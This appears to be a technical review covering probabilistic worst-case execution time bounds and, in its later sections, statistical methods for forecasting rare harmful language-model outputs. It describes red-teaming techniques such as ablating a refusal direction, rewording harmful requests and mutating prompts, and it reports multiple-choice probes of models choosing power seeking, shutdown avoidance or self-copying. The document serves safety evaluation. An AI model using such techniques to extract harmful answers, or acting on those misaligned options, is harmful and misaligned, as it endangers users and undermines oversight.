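Researchers have used the term pWCET to mean either a degree of confidence that a stated time is longer than the longest possible run, or a distribution that lies above the distribution of actual running times. In 2019 Robert Davis and Liliana Cucu-Grosjean adopted the second sense, defining the pWCET as the lowest distribution that is an upper bound in every valid scenario of operation. Engineers want to treat the pWCETs of successive runs as independent so they can combine them to calculate how likely a group of programs is to miss a deadline. *What Really is pWCET?* (Bozhko, Marković and colleagues, 2023) shows that this definition alone does not justify assuming independence.

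One example comes from Davis and Cucu-Grosjean. A program cycles through four paths that take 10, 20, 30 and 40 time units, each give or take 2, and nobody knows which path comes first. Any single run is equally likely to take each path, so a distribution with equal chances of 12, 22, 32 and 42 is an upper bound for that run's time. If the program runs four times in a period of 200 units, it takes at least 8 + 18 + 28 + 38 = 92 units in total. That leaves at most 108 units for a less urgent program that needs 110, so the second program always misses its deadline. But four independent draws from the upper bound add up to 90 or less about 26% of the time, so a calculation that treats the runs as independent wrongly gives the second program about a 26% chance of finishing on time.

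Bozhko and colleagues' axiomatic definition adds a condition. It divides all the possible histories of the system into groups, according to circumstances such as the path taken or the state of the hardware. Within each group, the running time T of the run in question must be independent of the times of all other runs. A distribution F is then a valid pWCET if, for every time x and every group,

Pr(T ≤ x, given the group) ≥ F(x)

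F must be an upper bound in each set of circumstances, not just on average over all of them. This must also hold for every pattern of arrival times.

In a small example from the paper, two runs each take 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. Their times are either equal or add up to 5, and the eight possible pairs are equally likely. Each run on its own is equally likely to take any of the four times. Treating the runs as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that both take 4 units, but the true probability is 1/8. The axiomatic definition is applied by dividing the histories into those in which the first run takes 1 or 4 units and those in which it takes 2 or 3. Within each group, the first run's two possible times are equally likely whatever the second run does. A distribution with equal chances of 2 and 4 is an upper bound in both groups. Two independent draws from it are both 4 with probability 1/4,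 which is safely above the true 1/8.

In the program with four paths, the first path determines all the later ones, so the pWCET has to cover the slowest path on every run. This gives a bound of about 160 units for four runs that actually take about 100. The bound is safe, but almost as pessimistic as using the single worst-case time.

Bozhko and colleagues proved that, under their definition of a pWCET, replacing the real running times with independent draws from the pWCETs never understates the probability of a late finish. The proof, which they checked with the Coq proof assistant, requires a scheduler under which a longer run never makes another program finish sooner, and not all schedulers meet this condition. In one of their examples, a program takes 3 or 4 units of time with equal probability. If it takes 3, a long, unimportant program starts early and makes an urgent one miss its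 deadline. An analyst who cautiously assumes times of 4 or 5 would conclude that the urgent program is never late, but it is late half the time.

The definition sets a stricter standard than an ordinary EVT fit meets. Suppose that a processor spends 1% of its time in a slow state. One program run in 10,000 overruns in that state, and none overrun outside it. A perfect fit to measurements from both states gives an overrun rate of one in a million, which is the correct long-run average. But if the slow state lasts an hour and the program runs ten times a second, the expected number of overruns in that hour is 3.6, while the average rate would predict 0.036.

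An engineer can sometimes find suitable groups without listing every history. Bozhko and colleagues cite work on a robotics program whose running times follow a hidden Markov model, in which the program moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own distribution of times. The states can serve as the groups, and the pWCET at each time is the highest of their exceedance curves. Bozhko and colleagues have not established which existing methods of estimating a pWCET satisfy their definition, or what observations an engineer would need to confirm that a given pWCET does.

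### Bounds without a fitted tail

Some researchers avoid EVT's choice of threshold by using inequalities that hold for any distribution. Let f be a non-negative function that rises with running time. Whenever a run takes at least b, f(X) is at least f(b), so the average of f(X) must be at least f(b) times the probability of such a run. Therefore

Pr(X ≥ b) ≤ E[f(X)]/f(b)

With f(X) = X, this is Markov's inequality. A method called MEMIK uses powers of X and, for each b, takes the lowest bound that any power gives.

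The bound is pessimistic even when the averages are known exactly. For an exponential distribution, the true level at one in a billion is 20.7 times the mean, while the best power gives 23.2 times the mean, 12% too high. For a power-law tail with shape 0.2, the best power gives a level 2.3 times the true one. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, attribute this pessimism to a few very long runs, which dominate the average of a high power. They replace the powers of X with powers of arctan(X/d) or tanh(X/d), where d is an adjustable scale. Both functions level off, so a very long run adds little more to the average than a moderately long one.

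They compared the methods on five functions of the Autoware driving software, running in a simulator. From 10,000 runs of each function, they estimated the time that one run in 100,000 exceeds. They divided the estimate by the corresponding time in a million runs, which had taken about two weeks to collect. A ratio below 1 means the estimate was too low.

| Function | MEMIK | Arctangent | Hyperbolic tangent |
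|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| B | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| C | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| D | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| E | 1.43 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

Every estimate exceeded its reference time, by 9% to 43%, and the new functions improved on MEMIK only slightly. The check extends one order of magnitude beyond the sample, and only about ten of the million runs exceed each reference time. Toba and colleagues also used samples of a million values from 12 artificial distributions and found no underestimates down to a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. They did not run EVT on the same data, but they cite an earlier study in which MEMIK outperformed EVT-based methods.

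Toba and colleagues describe their bounds as theoretically safe, which is true only if the average of f(X) is correct. In practice they calculate it from the sample, so it leaves out any slow mode that the sample missed. The method also still requires choosing a power. For any b above the longest measured run, the bound calculated from the sample shrinks to zero as the power increases, so an unrestricted search would put the probability of longer runs at zero. All three methods therefore limit the power by a rule. The scale d matters too, and Toba and colleagues attribute some poor results for the hyperbolic tangent to searching an unsuitable range of d.

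No method can give a bound below the rule of three's without such assumptions. If the true overrun rate is just under 3/n, n independent runs will contain no overrun slightly more than 5% of the time. A method that gave a lower figure after every clean sample would be wrong too often to count as a 95% upper bound, unless it assumed something about the distribution. For 10,000 runs, the rule of three's bound is thirty times the probability for which Toba and colleagues made estimates from samples of that size.

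## Forecasting rare language model behaviour and checking it on held-out queries

Extrapolations are easy to check with language models, unlike in most execution-time work. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, generated sets of 100,000 queries, fitted a tail to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and compared the forecast with the results from up to 90,000 others. They drew the test queries and the held-out queries from the same distribution, so their experiments test whether forecasts hold as the number of queries grows, but not whether they hold when users start asking different things.

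### From pass or fail to a graded score

The forecast starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can differ widely between queries that all pass an ordinary test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

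Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The inner part, −log p, is large when the behaviour is improbable and falls to zero as it becomes certain. The second logarithm and minus sign turn this into a score that rises with p and has no upper limit. A probability of 10⁻⁶ scores −2.63, 0.5 scores 0.37, and 0.99 scores 4.6. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, whereas a straight line fitted to the probabilities themselves could exceed 1.

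The Gumbel-tail method then works as follows:

1. Score all m test queries and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Estimate the survival probability S of each, which is the fraction of all possible queries that would score higher. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from the published graph that the i-th highest score gets the value i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by least squares.
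4. To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. A straight line on this graph is an exponential tail, so the method is equivalent to using a GPD with its shape parameter fixed at zero. Converted back to probabilities, the line becomes a power law:

−log p = C × n^(1/a)

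Here C is a constant, and p is the threshold such that one query in n has an elicitation probability above p. Each tenfold increase in n divides −log p by the same factor.

EVT allows shapes other than zero. To support setting the shape to zero, Jones and colleagues point out that the maxima of many distributions approach a Gumbel, and they draw an analogy with training. As a model trains, its average −log p on correct text falls roughly as a power of the computation used. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is, like training, a kind of search, so they expect the −log p of the riskiest query to fall as a power of the number of queries. They offer this as intuition rather than proof.

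### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The ten highest scores range from about the 1-in-100 query to the 1-in-1,000 query. If the fitted line gives the 1-in-100 query a probability p of 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 query a probability of 10⁻⁴, then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5.

| One query in | −log₁₀ p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
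|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | −1.00 | 0.065 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The riskiest queries in the test would almost never produce a harmful answer, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce one in every 60 attempts.

With only ten scores, the standard error of the slope is at least about 30%, even if the tail is exactly exponential. If the line still passes through the 1-in-1,000 query, changing the slope by 30% in either direction moves the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query from 0.017 to 0.005 or 0.04.

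Chance adds a further error that no method can remove, because the worst of 100,000 actual queries may be more or less risky than the 1-in-100,000 level. If the line in the table were exactly right, the worst query would have a probability between 0.007 and 0.09 in 90% of deployments. This range spans many more orders of magnitude when the probabilities are small. With the same slope but a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰, it would run from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶. Forecast errors for very unlikely answers are therefore hard to compare with errors for likely ones.

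### Three measures of risk

The fitted line leads to forecasts of three quantities.

**Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast is the value in the last column of the table.

Reading the table from right to left gives the **behaviour frequency**, the fraction of queries above a chosen threshold. In the example, the probability exceeds 0.1 for about one query in 2.6 million and 0.5 for about one in 2.4 billion. These frequencies are far more sensitive to the slope than the worst-query risk is. Changing the slope by 30% moves the second frequency to about one in 81 million or one in 1.3 trillion, depending on the direction of the change.

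Jones and colleagues use a simulation to estimate **aggregate risk**, the chance of at least one harmful answer when n queries are each answered once. They draw most queries from the measured probabilities and use the line for any query rarer than one in m. In the example, the line gives about 1.3 harmful answers per million queries, so a million queries have a 74% chance of producing at least one, even though the forecast probability for the worst query is only 0.065. More than 90% of the expected harmful answers come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, so averaging the probabilities in a typical test of 1,000 queries would miss most of the risk.

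### Requests for dangerous information

In their first set of experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether a model would reveal how to make or handle 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries intended to draw out a particular fact, then removed queries that already contained that fact. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants.

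In most of these experiments, the behaviour was one specific sentence containing the fact. A single pass through the model gives the exact probability of a given sentence, so scoring 100,000 queries was practical. But a model can reveal the same fact in many other words, so a reliable bound on that sentence's probability would not bound the overall probability of a harmful answer.

The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −log p is lognormal. Its estimate of the tail therefore depended mostly on ordinary queries. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The last two rows are for a separate experiment on misaligned actions.

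| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Lognormal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail method was better throughout and gained more from extra data. When the test set grew from 100 queries to 1,000, its average error in worst-query risk fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude, while the other method's fell by 0.08. But an average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude is a factor of 47. Jones and colleagues also report absolute errors below 0.02, which is weak evidence of accuracy here because the probabilities were tiny.

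The Gumbel-tail forecast for the worst query was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal method. As with the longest of n program runs, even the exact one-in-n level would fall below the worst query in 63% of such comparisons, so the Gumbel-tail forecasts tend to overestimate risk. They still can't serve as 95% upper bounds, which should be too low at most 5% of the time.

To forecast behaviour frequency, the team used the probability of a single keyword, given the words before it in the target sentence. This corresponds to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer. Keyword probabilities are higher than whole-sentence probabilities, so some crossed thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9. The team repeated each forecast with 1,000 random test sets. Averaging the forecasts across test sets reduced the error from 0.80 to 0.38, so much of the error came from which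 queries a test set happened to contain, and a developer with only one test set cannot reduce it this way.

The comparison with the lognormal method also makes these results look stronger than they are. The team made a forecast only when the true frequency was below one in m, and a set of 100,000 queries cannot measure a non-zero frequency below one in 100,000. So for a test of 1,000 queries, the true frequency had to lie between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. A fixed guess of one in 10,000 would never be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The Gumbel-tail method's average error for tests of this size was a factor of about six (0.76 in log base 10).

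The aggregate-risk experiment used up to 500,000 queries, but the team drew them repeatedly from the same 100,000. The error grew only slightly, from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000. However, the larger samples contained no new rare queries, so they did not extend the check beyond 100,000.

### Within a factor of ten: 72% or 86%

Jones and colleagues give two figures for how often their worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. In their results section they report 72%, across the whole range of test and deployment sizes. The 86% in their introduction and public summary is only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

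That is a favourable case, because a test of 900 queries is close to the largest size they used, and larger tests gave better forecasts. The average error was also unusually low at 90,000 queries. With tests of 1,000 queries, it was 1.21 at 90,000, compared with 1.46 at 70,000 and 1.43 at 80,000. There is no obvious reason for a longer extrapolation to be more accurate, so chance probably played a part. A set of 100,000 queries allows only one split into 900 and 90,000, so there are at most 76 forecasts from 19 substances and four models.

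The 72% success rate also doesn't measure how large the misses were. If it covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude, the successful forecasts contributed at most 0.72 to that average. The other 28% must then have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 2,500, since (1.67 − 0.72)/0.28 = 3.4.

### Forecasts from sampled answers

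To get closer to actual harm, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. This method counts harmful answers regardless of their wording, but it also counts refusals that mention the keyword. For each case, the team sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers per query where the behaviour was rarer. They excluded cases where an initial check had found a query that elicited the behaviour at least half the time, because a developer would not need a forecast there.

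They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 1,000 to 10,000 future queries. The main text gives an average absolute error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, but the appendix gives 0.12. Assuming that the worst future query would match the worst test query gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude.

The most useful cases for a developer were those where no test query reached a probability of 0.5 but some held-out query did. The forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of these cases.

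These errors are much smaller than those for whole sentences, partly because the highest probabilities here were close to 1, where a forecast cannot be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Sampling noise also affects the held-out measurements used to check the forecasts. If each of 10,000 queries had a real elicitation probability of 0.01, and a researcher sampled 100 answers to each, the highest measured fraction would typically be 0.06 or 0.07. The test scores are noisy in the same way, so a forecast can agree with the held-out maximum while both are too high.

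Sampling also takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the riskiest, and using importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later developed for this purpose.

### Misaligned actions

The second set of experiments involved no attacker. Developers often set a model's role with standing instructions called a system prompt. Jones and colleagues asked whether some rare system prompt would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a harmful action. They used the same model to generate about 100,000 system prompts, which combined 21 fields of work with 15 tones and various levels of detail.

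They paired these with 107 multiple-choice questions about the model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency wants help with its decisions, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

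The Gumbel-tail method's worst-query forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal method. But on some questions, a system prompt in the test set had already made the misaligned answer the likelier one, so the worst case had little room to rise. On the other questions, the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the lognormal one. When the team combined the answers to ten questions into one measure of a trait, the advantage disappeared, with average absolute errors of 0.07 and 0.06 respectively.

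The method did better at forecasting how many system prompts would make the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, with an average error of 1.05 orders of magnitude compared with 4.10. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

### Choosing where to search

A forecast can be useful for planning even when it is too uncertain to support a safety claim. Jones and colleagues considered a developer who searches for dangerous queries with a fixed budget. The developer can have Claude 3.5 Haiku write many queries, or have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write fewer but better ones at 10 to 100 times the cost per query. They used 100 to 1,000 queries from each model to forecast which option would find the query with the highest elicitation probability.

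Choosing by the forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. The forecast's accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated.

They suggest that after release, a developer could similarly track the highest elicitation probability among real queries and refit the line as new queries arrive. This would also catch some changes in what users ask.

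### The straight line beyond the test range

Jones and colleagues drew every query for a given substance independently from the same prompt-writing procedure, so the scores are i.i.d. by construction, much as running times are on a processor with randomised caches. Real users copy each other's prompts and attackers adapt to the model's answers, but the experiments included neither behaviour.

The held-out sets were at most 900 times as large as the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect that extending the forecast to billions of queries needs "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic graph, but an error in the tail's shape affects the forecast more the further it is extended. In the worked example, where the shape is zero, the forecast is 0.017 for the 1-in-100,000 query and 0.45 for the 1-in-a-billion query. With the same slope at the 1-in-1,000 query, a shape of 0.1 raises these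 forecasts to 0.037 and 0.95, and a shape of −0.1 lowers them to 0.008 and 0.085.

Ten scores are too few to distinguish these shapes, because the standard error of a shape fitted to ten excesses is about 0.3. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that even 100 excesses can give a misleading estimate. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the shape of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot's fitted curves had also passed a goodness-of-fit test.

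Zhou's larger samples give some indirect support for the straight line. An automatic classifier scored one answer per prompt for its probability of being toxic. On that scale, the tails of the scores for four open models looked very heavy, with shapes of 0.9 to 1.2, and the GPD fitted three of them badly. Zhou then converted the probabilities to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit. The shapes for the top 1% of scores fell to between −0.18 and −0.004, and all four fits passed the test. For two of the models, the 95% interval lay entirely below zero, which would make a straight line overestimate the far tail. These scores measure how toxic an answer is, not how likely the model is to produce it, so they show that an exponential tail is plausible for this kind of data but don't test it for ψ.

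### Tests by other researchers

Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case among unseen queries, but without fitting a tail. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and they randomly assigned 30% of these 7,725 queries to a test set and the rest to a simulated deployment. They estimated the chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the fraction of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ. The predictions were close to the observed results. This was easier than extrapolation, because the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets. The formula also gives zero chance that a new query will exceed the highest elicitation probability in the test set.

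Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate over repeated attempts at the same requests. They assume that the probability of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Their method estimates how much a persistent attacker gains on known requests, but not how risky an unseen request could be.

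Schwarzer and Niekum come closest to a replication. They applied the Gumbel-tail method to 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in the moderation data of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model's reply began with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with different prompts.

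With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the highest observed probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Both extremes came from Gemma 3, where the ratio was 5 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 246 for the 27-billion-parameter model, but neither family showed a steady trend with model size.

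This test is harsher than the original in two ways. The factors come from each model's worst deployment size, and the line is fitted to ten of the 44 scores, almost a quarter of the sample, so it describes fairly ordinary prompts as well as the tail. But these forecasts underestimate the risk, while the original forecasts more often overestimated it. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute such errors to the shape of the tail and to rare kinds of prompt that a test set lacks.

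They did not repeat the experiments on dangerous substances because that would have required releasing material that could help someone cause harm. The original results therefore still rest on Anthropic's own tests of Claude models from 2024. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 date from 2025, and none of these later studies checks the Gumbel-tail forecast on a leading model of 2026.

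## Measuring rare AI failures by sampling them more often

EVT uses cases that fell short of failing to estimate how often failures occur. The main alternative is to change the sampling so that failures become common, count them, and correct for the change. This method uses actual failures and doesn't require assuming a shape for the tail. The correction is mathematically exact, but the estimate will usually be too low if the altered sampling rarely produces some important kind of failure.

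### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives the answer x to a certain query, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The query's elicitation probability is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Now take a second distribution, q(x), that produces harmful answers more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

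The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from q, in which each harmful answer counts as its weight, p(x)/q(x), instead of 1. To estimate this average by importance sampling, the analyst draws k answers from q, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by k. Over many repetitions, the average estimate approaches the true probability, provided that q can produce every harmful answer that the original model can.

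Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives it 20% of the time. Each harmful answer from the altered version gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. Its standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

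Suppose the original model also has a second harmful answer, which it gives nine times in 10,000 but which the altered version gives only once in 100,000. The true probability of harm is then 0.001. A sample of 500 has a 99.5% chance of missing the second answer, in which case the estimate will be about 0.0001, ten times too low. In the other 0.5% of samples, the second answer appears with a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to about 0.18. The average over all samples is still correct, but nearly every analyst will report a figure that is too low, with an apparent error of only 9%.

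### Making a model unsafe on purpose

Angell and colleagues, who got harmful answers to most requests by sampling Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly, obtained q by altering the model. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) for harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of request gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse less often.

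Removing too much of it makes the altered model's answers unlike the original's, and the weights then vary so much that the estimate becomes unreliable. The team therefore also blended the altered model's word probabilities with the original's, and let the altered model write only the first part of an answer before the original took over. They chose the settings using 10% of the requests and applied them to the rest.

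The table covers 313 plainly worded requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. It gives the percentage that got at least one harmful answer, first when the model answered once, using the most probable word at each step, and then when it answered 10,000 times by random sampling.

| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
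| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The team then compared direct counts from the 10,000 answers with importance sampling estimates from 1,000 answers. The two agreed for most requests, and the overall saving was a factor of 10 to 20. The method also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts, each tested on 20 harmless but leading questions. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

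This check provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. Even ten harmful answers out of 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 5 and 18 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests that produced no harmful answers in the direct sample, which would include most requests with a very low probability of producing one.

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and importance sampling can magnify its mistakes. In the example with one harmful answer, the altered model gives a harmless answer 80% of the time and the original model does so 99.99% of the time, so harmless answers have an average weight of 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a sample of 500, the estimate rises by 0.0025, which is 25 times the true probability of a harmful answer.

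### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to measure how much a request's wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past any safeguards. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 1 in 200 billion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 in 100.

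The higher figures are more credible because a direct check supports them. The check used 100 requests, with 100 answers to each. The share of requests that drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was 11% with the original wording and 61% with the riskiest rewording. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² has no such support. It means that the original model would almost never give the harmful answers the altered model produced, but the original may have other, more likely harmful answers that were not in the sample.

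The team used the same rewordings to predict the worst case among unseen queries. They present this as an application of EVT, although it doesn't involve fitting a tail. The simulated deployment was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, and the random split left a 96% chance that all 309 requests had at least one rewording in the test set. There was also a 70% chance that the riskiest rewording fell in the deployment set, in which case the team's formula would have given it zero probability.

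The close match between prediction and outcome therefore shows that results on some rewordings of a request predict results on the others as a group. To test a prediction about new requests, the team could have kept all 25 rewordings of each request on the same side of the split.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Importance sampling needs a distribution in which failures are common, and a tester without access to the model's weights may have no way to construct one. Another approach reaches the failure through a chain of likelier events. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are increasingly severe, and each includes the next, then

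Pr(F₃) = Pr(F₁) × Pr(F₂ given F₁) × Pr(F₃ given F₂)

Three events with conditional probabilities of one in ten give a total of one in 1,000, and each factor is easy to measure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this idea to prompts. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only the ability to send prompts and read answers. One behaviour they studied is an answer that runs to at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which wastes computing power. The procedure is as follows:

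1. Send 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first level.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer also reaches the level. After 900 more evaluations there are again 1,000 prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the next level would be at or beyond the target, then count how many of the current prompts reach the target.

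For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. The final estimate of 3.35 in 10,000 implies that 335 of the last 1,000 prompts reached 20,000 tokens, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335. This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of direct samples would have found about one answer that long. If the prompts at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to match that precision. The actual error is larger, because many of the prompts are slight variations of one another.

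Each further tenfold drop in probability takes only 900 more evaluations, so an event with a probability of one in a billion would take about 8,200. Bounding it by counting would take three billion clean tests. But Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against direct sampling in only four cases, with five runs each. The average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling in all four, and they claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these cases cover.

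The method's estimates also depend heavily on the source of the random prompts. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points in the space where a chosen language model represents its vocabulary, and takes the token nearest to each point. The resulting strings of tokens are not chosen for their meaning, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token answer was 0.545 with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.0093 with prompts built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

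Like EVT, splitting needs a graded score. Answer length is graded, but a record that only marks each answer as a refusal or as harmful has no intermediate levels. Even with a good score, splitting may miss a separate group of dangerous prompts if the first 1,000 include none of them, because small changes to the kept prompts may never reach that group.

### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

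The hardest numerical test of these methods uses much smaller models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token as its most probable next one. They worked with the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The motive, described in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, is that such estimates might help reduce worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it appears to be in training.

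The models had one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions, and selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave four methods only 65,536 model calls each.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One raised the probability of input tokens that pushed the model towards the target, treating each position in the input separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could also find combinations of tokens that had this effect together. The third method split the model's final activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The fourth, which was the closest to EVT, fitted a normal distribution to the margin by which the target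 token scored below the top token, and extended the curve to the point where the target token would score highest.

The two forms of importance sampling did best, followed by the recombining method. The fitted normal curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. This is another case in which a curve fitted to the bulk of the data described the far tail badly. It doesn't show that a GPD would have failed, because Wu and Hilton did not try one.

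The best way to compare such estimates is itself uncertain. Ordinary error is useless, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event is wrong by only a billionth. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting an honest estimate. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, as importance sampling estimates often are when the search finds no failure. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the known answers, which a developer facing a real rare failure would not have.

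Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed the need for this adjustment. For a true probability p and an estimate e, their loss is

∫ from p to e of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting it to 1.5 penalises a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate equally.

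They also tried a new estimator that applies splitting to the model's activations instead of its inputs. Its score is the margin between the target token and the strongest competing token. With α at 1.5, it beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombining method on the two-layer model. With α at 2, the recombining method beat the new estimator, because the recombining method tends to overestimate and this loss penalizes underestimates more.

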